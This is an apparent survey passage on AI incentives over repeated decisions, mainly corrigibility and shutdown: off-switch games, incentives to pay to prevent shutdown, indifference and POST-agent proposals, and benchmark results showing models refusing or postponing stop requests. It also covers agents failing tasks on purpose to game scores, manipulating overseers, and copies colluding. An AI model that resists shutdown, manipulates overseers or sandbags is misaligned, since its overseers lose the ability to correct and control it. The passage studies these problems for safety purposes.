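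Researchers have since found much better rules. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), if the buyer's value never changes and the buyer discounts the future, the lowest achievable regret grows only as log log T, which is about 2.6 at a million rounds and 3.0 at a billion. The impossibility result for a buyer who does not discount still holds. This matters for AI agents because a bidding agent with a long horizon could be much more patient than the advertisers that Amin and colleagues had in mind.

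Sellers can avoid the problem by setting each buyer's price using only other buyers' choices. A buyer then cannot lower its own future price by refusing to buy. But the method requires many similar buyers who do not coordinate, and copies of one AI agent may coordinate.

### A rule that keeps bidders honest over time

In a one-round auction, bidders are honest if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's bid decides whether it wins but not how much it pays, and the price equals what its presence costs the others. In 2010, Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended this principle to repeated decisions with their dynamic pivot mechanism. In each round:

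1. Every agent reports its current private information.
2. The operator finds the plan with the highest total expected benefit from now on, discounted over time, and carries out its first step.
3. Each agent pays what its presence in this round costs the others. This is the most that the others could expect from now on without the agent, minus what they can expect if this step goes ahead and the agent then leaves.
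4. The next round starts with new reports.

Suppose two AI agents need a computer for one day each. A's job is worth 10 if it runs today, B's is worth 6, and the discount factor is 0.9 per day. Running A first gives a total of 10 + 5.4 = 15.4, and running B first gives 6 + 9 = 15, so A goes first. Without A, B would get 6 today. Waiting reduces that to 5.4, so A pays the difference of 0.6. B pays nothing tomorrow, since it delays nobody.

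Neither A nor B gains by lying. A's net benefit from telling the truth is 9.4. If A claimed that its job was worth only 5, the job would run tomorrow for free and A would get 9. If B claimed 11 in order to go first, it would delay A's job, pay 1 and be left with 5 instead of 5.4.

The rule works in general because an agent's own benefit minus its payments equals the total benefit of all agents minus an amount it cannot influence. The agent therefore wants the plan with the highest total, and the operator can find this plan only if the reports are true. By the one-shot deviation principle, checking one report at a time is enough. There is no ratchet effect, because an agent's price depends on the others' benefits. If A reveals today that it would pay 10, its own price does not rise tomorrow as a result.

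The mechanism depends on several assumptions:

- Each agent's utility is its benefit minus its payments.
- An agent's private information concerns only its own benefit and does not help to predict the other agents' information.
- The operator knows how likely each agent's benefits are to change, and all parties use the same discount factor.
- The operator commits to the rule. Otherwise it could use A's report to charge A more.

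Honesty is then each agent's best choice in every round, whatever the others know, as long as the others are honest too. The second assumption rules out the market with Alice and Bob, because Alice's bit helps determine what Bob should forecast. The mechanism also earns the operator little money, only 0.6 in the example for work worth 15.4. If A and B had the same owner, they could coordinate their reports to avoid even this payment.

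### Forecasts that change what they predict

The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. If it does, honesty can fail even in a single round. Suppose depositors read a forecast r of the probability of a bank run, and that the actual probability is then 0.3 + 0.5r. The only forecast that comes true on average is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. But with the quadratic score, the forecaster's expected score is

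−(0.3 − 0.1r)

The expected score is −0.24 at the accurate forecast of 0.6 and −0.20 at r = 1. The forecaster therefore does best to announce that a run is certain, which raises its actual probability to 0.8. This forecast is less accurate, but it makes the outcome easier to predict. Armstrong's coin toss removes this incentive by rewarding a forecast only when nobody reads it.

Repeated forecasting can lead to a forecast of 0.6 or to a forecast that a run is certain. If a developer regularly retrains a model to match how often runs followed its last forecast, and the model starts at 0, its forecasts will be 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on towards 0.6. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this situation performative prediction and proved that, under certain conditions on how the model learns, such retraining settles if outcomes respond weakly enough to forecasts. If the developer instead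 runs several forecasters, each with its own audience, and keeps the one with the best scores, selection favours the one that forecasts a run with certainty. As in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection among agents can reward an influence on outcomes that each agent's own training ignores.

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues examined whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. They showed that for yes-or-no events, if a forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can make the best report arbitrarily close to a forecast that comes true. This is impossible in general when there are more than two possible outcomes.

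An AI agent can also use its later actions to influence an outcome it has forecast. Suppose an agent states its chance of completing a task before attempting it, and succeeds 70% of the time if it tries. If it is rewarded only by the quadratic score, an agent that forecasts honestly and tries gets −0.21 on average, while one that forecasts failure and then fails on purpose gets 0. Damani and colleagues' reward adds a point for success, so honest effort gets 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average and deliberate failure still gets 0. The reward for success must outweigh what the agent can gain by making itself predictable.

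Traders who can affect a market's outcome may also work together. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a case in which Alice and Bob can both trade on a result and vote on it. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice's price reflects the result she expects. If he is likely to trade, they collude, and she chooses a price that lets them split the profit rather than one that reflects the expected result. A sponsor who looked only at the price could not easily tell the two cases apart.

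## Accepting shutdown over many steps

An agent that acts more than once may influence whether people can switch it off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts shutdown and other corrections. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out four requirements for such an agent. It should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or switch it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair safety measures that break, and stay correctable as it modifies itself or builds new systems. The best-known argument that an agent can have a reason to accept shutdown concerns a single decision.

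### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, and has three options:

- **Act** without asking, which yields U.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Wait** for the human, who either allows the action (U) or switches the robot off (0).

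Suppose the robot thinks U is 4 with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25, and the human knows which. Acting is worth 3 − 1 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 3, because the human stops the action when it would do harm. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)])

which is 1 here. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only if the robot already knows which choice is right. This is the value of information again, since the human's decision tells the robot whether the action is good.

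The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models an unreliable human as one who sometimes picks the worse option. If this happens with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 4e, so the robot waits only if e is below 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some agents should not wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

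Repetition can erode the incentive to wait even if the human stays equally reliable. Suppose the robot has seen the human's answers in many similar cases and now puts the probability of harm at 1%. The gain from waiting has fallen from 1 to 0.04, and a small penalty for each question, or a human who errs more than 1% of the time, would eliminate it. This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an agent of this kind may ignore instructions if it started with wrong beliefs about what people want, which is when correction matters most.

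### When the agent knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the assistant can tell which. The operating system is equally likely to be any of three versions. The table shows what running the code is worth to both the person and the assistant. Not running it is worth 0.

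| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person knows only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by asking every time. The person allows the code on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1.

Now let the person see the full version number. If the assistant always asks, the person refuses on version 1.0, because the code might be type B, and agrees on the others. The average is 7/6. The assistant can raise this to 4/3 by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. The person can then infer from a question that the code is type B, so they refuse on version 1.0 and otherwise agree. Giving the person more information has therefore led the assistant to ask less. The drawback is that type A sometimes runs on version 1.1, where the person would have stopped it had they known the type.

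Always waiting is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell them all of it. Otherwise, better communication can make the assistant wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game where adding one possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. Their model assumes that both sides want the same thing, that asking takes no time or effort, and that they interact only once.

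### What a second period adds

Consider an agent that earns 1 in period two if it is still running. There is a 0.3 chance that people shut it down before then, and in period one it can pay 0.1 to rule this out. If it counts only period one, paying costs 0.1 and gains nothing. If it counts both periods, it expects

- 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if it does not pay
- 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it pays

so it pays. With a discount factor of δ, it pays whenever 0.3δ is more than 0.1, which means δ above 1/3. If surviving period one lets it earn 1 in each of n later periods, paying protects an expected 0.3n, before discounting, for the same 0.1.

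The agent has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown because shutdown affects its later reward, even if it has no drive to survive. Myopic training would remove this incentive but also reduce the agent's foresight, as described earlier. The off-switch robot differs because its payoff depends on whether the human was right to switch it off, whereas this agent earns 1 for running whether or not the human was right.

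The sign of the reward also matters over several steps. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't affect a single choice, but it does affect a sequence of choices because they determine how many payoffs the agent receives. If the agent lost 1 in period two instead of earning 1, it would want people to shut it down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier result that an optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can if its rewards are zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else. Such an agent is fairly safe but does no useful work.

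*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) argues that trained agents will often prefer to keep running. An agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other situations and collect their reward repeatedly. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for one of these other situations, shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, there is at least one that does not.

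This applies to real agents only if training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad (2026) rejects that assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* because models generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

Several other problems arise only over time:

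- **Influencing the instruction.** An agent can deceive its overseers so that they never ask it to stop, or make itself so useful that they cannot afford to.
- **Successors.** An agent can start other agents that continue after it has shut down.
- **Learning from interruptions.** As *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a learner can come to avoid or seek repeated interruptions. Q-learning avoids this problem because it values a situation by the best action available there, even if an interruption forced a different one.
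- **Gradual loss of control.** Each of many steps may weaken oversight too little for anyone to notice.

### Compensating the agent

One early remedy, utility indifference, gives the agent a reward to compensate it when people shut it down. If this reward is 1 in the two-period case, the agent gets 1 if it doesn't try to influence the shutdown and 0.9 if it does, so it doesn't try.

The compensation has to be close to what the agent would have earned without shutdown. Suppose the agent can also give up 0.1 in reward to make shutdown certain. It then gives up reward to prevent shutdown if the compensation is below 0.67 and to cause it if the compensation is above 1.14. If 100 periods of reward are at stake, the compensation has to lie between 99.67 and 100.14, so the designer needs a far more accurate estimate of what the agent would have earned. The acceptable range shrinks to a single point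 as the reward the agent must give up to interfere approaches zero.

Carey and Everitt also note that an agent with exact compensation plans as if no shutdown instruction will come, so it has no reason to prepare for one and may build other agents that ignore it. Under a variant called causal indifference, the agent prepares both for receiving the instruction and for not receiving it, but disregards its own influence on which happens. This agent avoids building agents that ignore the instruction, but still has no incentive to keep its overseers properly informed.

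### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt approach the problem by defining what safe behaviour would be. Their basic model already has two decisions. The agent first does something that may affect whether the human asks it to stop, and then decides how to respond. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** If the human asks for shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is shutdown.
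- **Vigilance:** The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** Shutting down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline of 0.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the agent does not harm the human on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which is worth 0 or more to the human on average if the agent is cautious.

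The "do" in the definition of obedience means that the agent would shut down even if someone changed the instruction from outside. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that fails this test. It manipulates users into giving the opposite of the instruction they would otherwise have given, then does the opposite of what they say. It stops exactly when stopping is best for the user, but it would not obey a user who simply wanted to be obeyed.

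To extend the model to many steps, Carey and Everitt define a separate problem at each one. The current decision is the response to the instruction, and all previous decisions together are the earlier influence on that instruction. The extension is valid only if all three conditions hold at every step, which is much harder than meeting them once. If an overseer is vigilant 99% of the time and lapses are independent, the chance of no lapse in 100 steps is about 37%. The overseer also has to anticipate what the agent will do later, because that affects whether continuing is worthwhile. Caution can also fail as an agent takes on more responsibility. For example, stopping an agent could be harmless on its first day but dangerous once it has begun to run an electricity network.

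The definitions also permit some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would not stop it, because the benefits outweigh the harm.

Carey and Everitt themselves raise the more basic objection that vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human. A designer who could specify that could give it to the agent as its goal and would have much less need for an off switch. The conditions are therefore more useful as something to approximate than as something to implement directly. For example, developers can train agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

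### Ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes objectives that do not require a full account of what people want. The agent has five utilities, with the most important first:

1. Wait for approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. If it acts without approval in a single round, its first utility falls from 1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 2α₁. The most it could gain on truthfulness, reversibility and the task is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, where B is the largest possible size of the task utility. If α₁ is large enough that the loss exceeds this gain, the agent always waits. The argument does not depend on what each party knows, so it avoids the problem that Garber and colleagues found.

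Nayebi's theorem for many rounds requires more. Each safety margin, which is the amount by which the loss from a violation exceeds any possible gain in that round, must also be greater than

2Mδ/(1 − δ)

where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the most the agent can earn in a round. Otherwise, rewards in later rounds could outweigh a violation now. Even the points for waiting could have this effect, because an agent that earns them in every round loses them when it shuts down.

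This condition restricts the theorem to agents that are almost myopic. The margin that protects against irreversible effects is at most α₄, the smallest of the four safety weights. Since M is more than 4α₄, the condition requires α₄ > 8α₄δ/(1 − δ), which holds only if δ is below 1/9. At δ = 1/9, a payoff two steps away counts for about 1% of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as δ approaches 1, but this cannot satisfy the condition because M grows as the gaps widen.

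The theorem also allows for errors in the learned utilities and the agent's planning. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible within T rounds is at most

εC(1 + 1/δ + … + 1/δᵀ⁻¹)

where ε measures the errors and C depends on the safety margins. At δ = 0.05, the sum in brackets is 1 for one round and about 168,000 for five. It grows so fast because a planner can come close to the best discounted total and still fail in a late round, which barely affects the total. For tasks with hundreds of steps, the bound is of no practical use. The theorem's guarantee that people benefit overall is weaker still, since it requires every safe round to yield the highest possible task utility.

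Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given program stops, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. One can still prove that a particular agent is safe. Checking an agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps is also feasible, so the impossibility comes from having no limit on the number of steps.

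Another response is to make the ranking absolute. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that obeying a shutdown instruction should come before any amount of task reward. The argument is stronger when an agent acts over many steps, because later rewards can add up to more than a fixed penalty for disobeying. Suppose the penalty is 10 and an agent that disobeys earns 1 per step, starting with the next step. Those rewards are worth 9 at a discount factor of δ = 0.9, so the agent obeys, but 19 at δ = 0.95, so it does not. Under an absolute ranking, the agent would obey at either value of δ. But a rule against disobeying would not stop it from preventing the instruction from being given, so the ranking has to cover that as well.

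### Agents that do not care how long they run

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proposes designing agents that do not care how long they run. In 2024, he proved that under standard assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when its shutdown button is not pressed will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it to be pressed. An agent avoids both behaviors only if it is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, and any small improvement to one outcome ends that indifference.

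In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. It chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths, even if one of them is improved. People can have a milder version of this pattern. Someone with no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream may still have none after chocolate chips improve the mint.

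Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is. It compares options by adding up the expected utility for each possible length:

Σ u(X | length l), summed over all lengths l that are possible

Suppose that in the two-period case, the agent can interfere with shutdown by giving up 0.1 reward, which cuts the chance of shutdown from 0.3 to 0.01. If it does not interfere, it gets 0 in the short trajectory and 1 in the long one, for a sum of 1. If it interferes, it gets −0.1 and 0.9, for a sum of 0.8. It therefore does not interfere, however many periods of reward are at stake. If interfering required giving up no reward, the sums would be equal and the agent might do it.

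An agent with no preference between long and short trajectories can lose out when it makes several choices. Suppose it has a long trajectory that earns 5. Because it has no preference in either swap, it may trade this for a short trajectory, then trade the short one for a long one that earns 4, and end up with less than it started with. The agent might avoid such losses by completing its preferences, which means forming the ones it lacks. Thornley answers that it can avoid them without doing so if it is a resolute chooser, meaning that it keeps to its plans. He argues that it matters little whether resolute choice is rational, as long as designers can train agents to do it.

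To train this pattern, developers put an agent through the same situation repeatedly, without letting it remember which trajectory lengths it chose before. The more often it has chosen a length, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again. With two lengths to choose from and the settings used in a recent experiment, an agent that has chosen the long trajectory twice gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it a third time and 1.11 times the normal reward for choosing the short one. Since the agent cannot remember its choices, it can vary them only by choosing at random, like the absentminded agent discussed earlier.

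*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested the method on simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks that collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The two kinds of network scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality in new worlds, where 1 means an agent is equally likely to choose a short or long run. They also collected 74% and 75% of the coin value available for the length they chose, which was 11% and 18% more than ordinary agents collected. A language model that chose between written descriptions of such worlds scored 0.96 for neutrality and 100% for usefulness. These tasks are much simpler than those AI agents do in practice.

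Thorstad argues that a neutral agent gives up a lot of value. In one of Cullen and colleagues' worlds, the agent can collect a coin worth 4 if it presses a button, or one worth 2 if it doesn't. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4, while a neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not show this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time.

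Thorstad also questions Thornley's framing of the problem, because the theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it found in the street but drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may still shut down when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad concludes that the theorem does not show it is hard to build agents that will stop before a catastrophe when asked.

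This objection is good if the request comes before the agent can interfere. But in the two-period case, the agent interferes in period one, before anyone has made a request, so a willingness to obey requests would not stop it. Similarly, a dog that drops food when told may learn to eat where its owner can't see. In this case, Thorstad's argument requires an agent that cares enough about people's wishes to leave them free to make the request.

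### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) presents a repeated version of the off-switch game. At every step, the agent decides whether to act alone or ask, and at the same time the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. An existing model proposes the actions, and training does not change that model.

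Overman and Bayati prove, under two assumptions, that if the agent gains by acting alone in some situation instead of asking, the human does not lose. The first assumption is that the game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, there is a single function Φ for both players, and whenever one player changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy. If the agent gains by asking less, Φ rises. The second assumption ensures that the other term does not fall when the agent asks less, so the human is no worse off.

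These assumptions serve the same purpose as the shared goal in the one-step game. Overman and Bayati present them as instructions for designers, who can meet the first by giving both players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. They tested the method in a grid world with lava, where the human could only pick random actions that avoided the lava. Both players learned to involve the human only near danger, and the agent reached its goal without entering the lava. The method also reduced safety violations when two 30-billion-parameter language models played the two roles in simulated tasks with software tools. The guarantee does not cover harms that the shared reward omits.

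### How language models respond to shutdown requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how seven models respond when asked to stop in the middle of a long task. They inserted a stop request into records of 150 programming tasks and work sessions, using six wordings and ten points in each record, for 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that proved the request came from its operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task counted as non-compliance.

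Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers (SWE-chat). The table gives the rates for each model. The last two columns come from smaller experiments without signatures. In one, the researchers repeated the command-line test. In the other, they hid 32 fake requests to stop in files and other data that the model read, and the model should have ignored them.

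| Model | Bug fixing | Command line | Developer sessions | Command line, no signatures | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
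| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model has to guess whether a request is genuine. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests but also many real ones, while Gemini obeyed most requests of both kinds. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. But in the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. The most common reason given in these cases was that the task came first.

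The effect of timing varied across settings. In the bug-fixing tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, and models more often explained that they had nearly finished. One would expect this of an agent that values completing the task, since less can still go wrong as the end approaches. But in the command-line tasks, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because Qwen became less suspicious of the requests. In the developer sessions, the rate hardly changed.

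Other experiments have found much higher rates of resistance. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models partway through a list of maths problems that continuing would lead to shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions clearer, which suggests that resistance depends heavily on how clearly people state the request.

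Biyani and colleagues' experiment tests obedience at one point in a task, but not vigilance, because the shutdown request always arrives. As they acknowledge, a model that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would get a perfect score. The models also pursued goals that the prompt gave them, so the results may not apply to goals acquired in training. The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 94.8% for the bug-fixing tests and 97.5% for the command-line tests. The developer sessions averaged 79%, about the same as real use.
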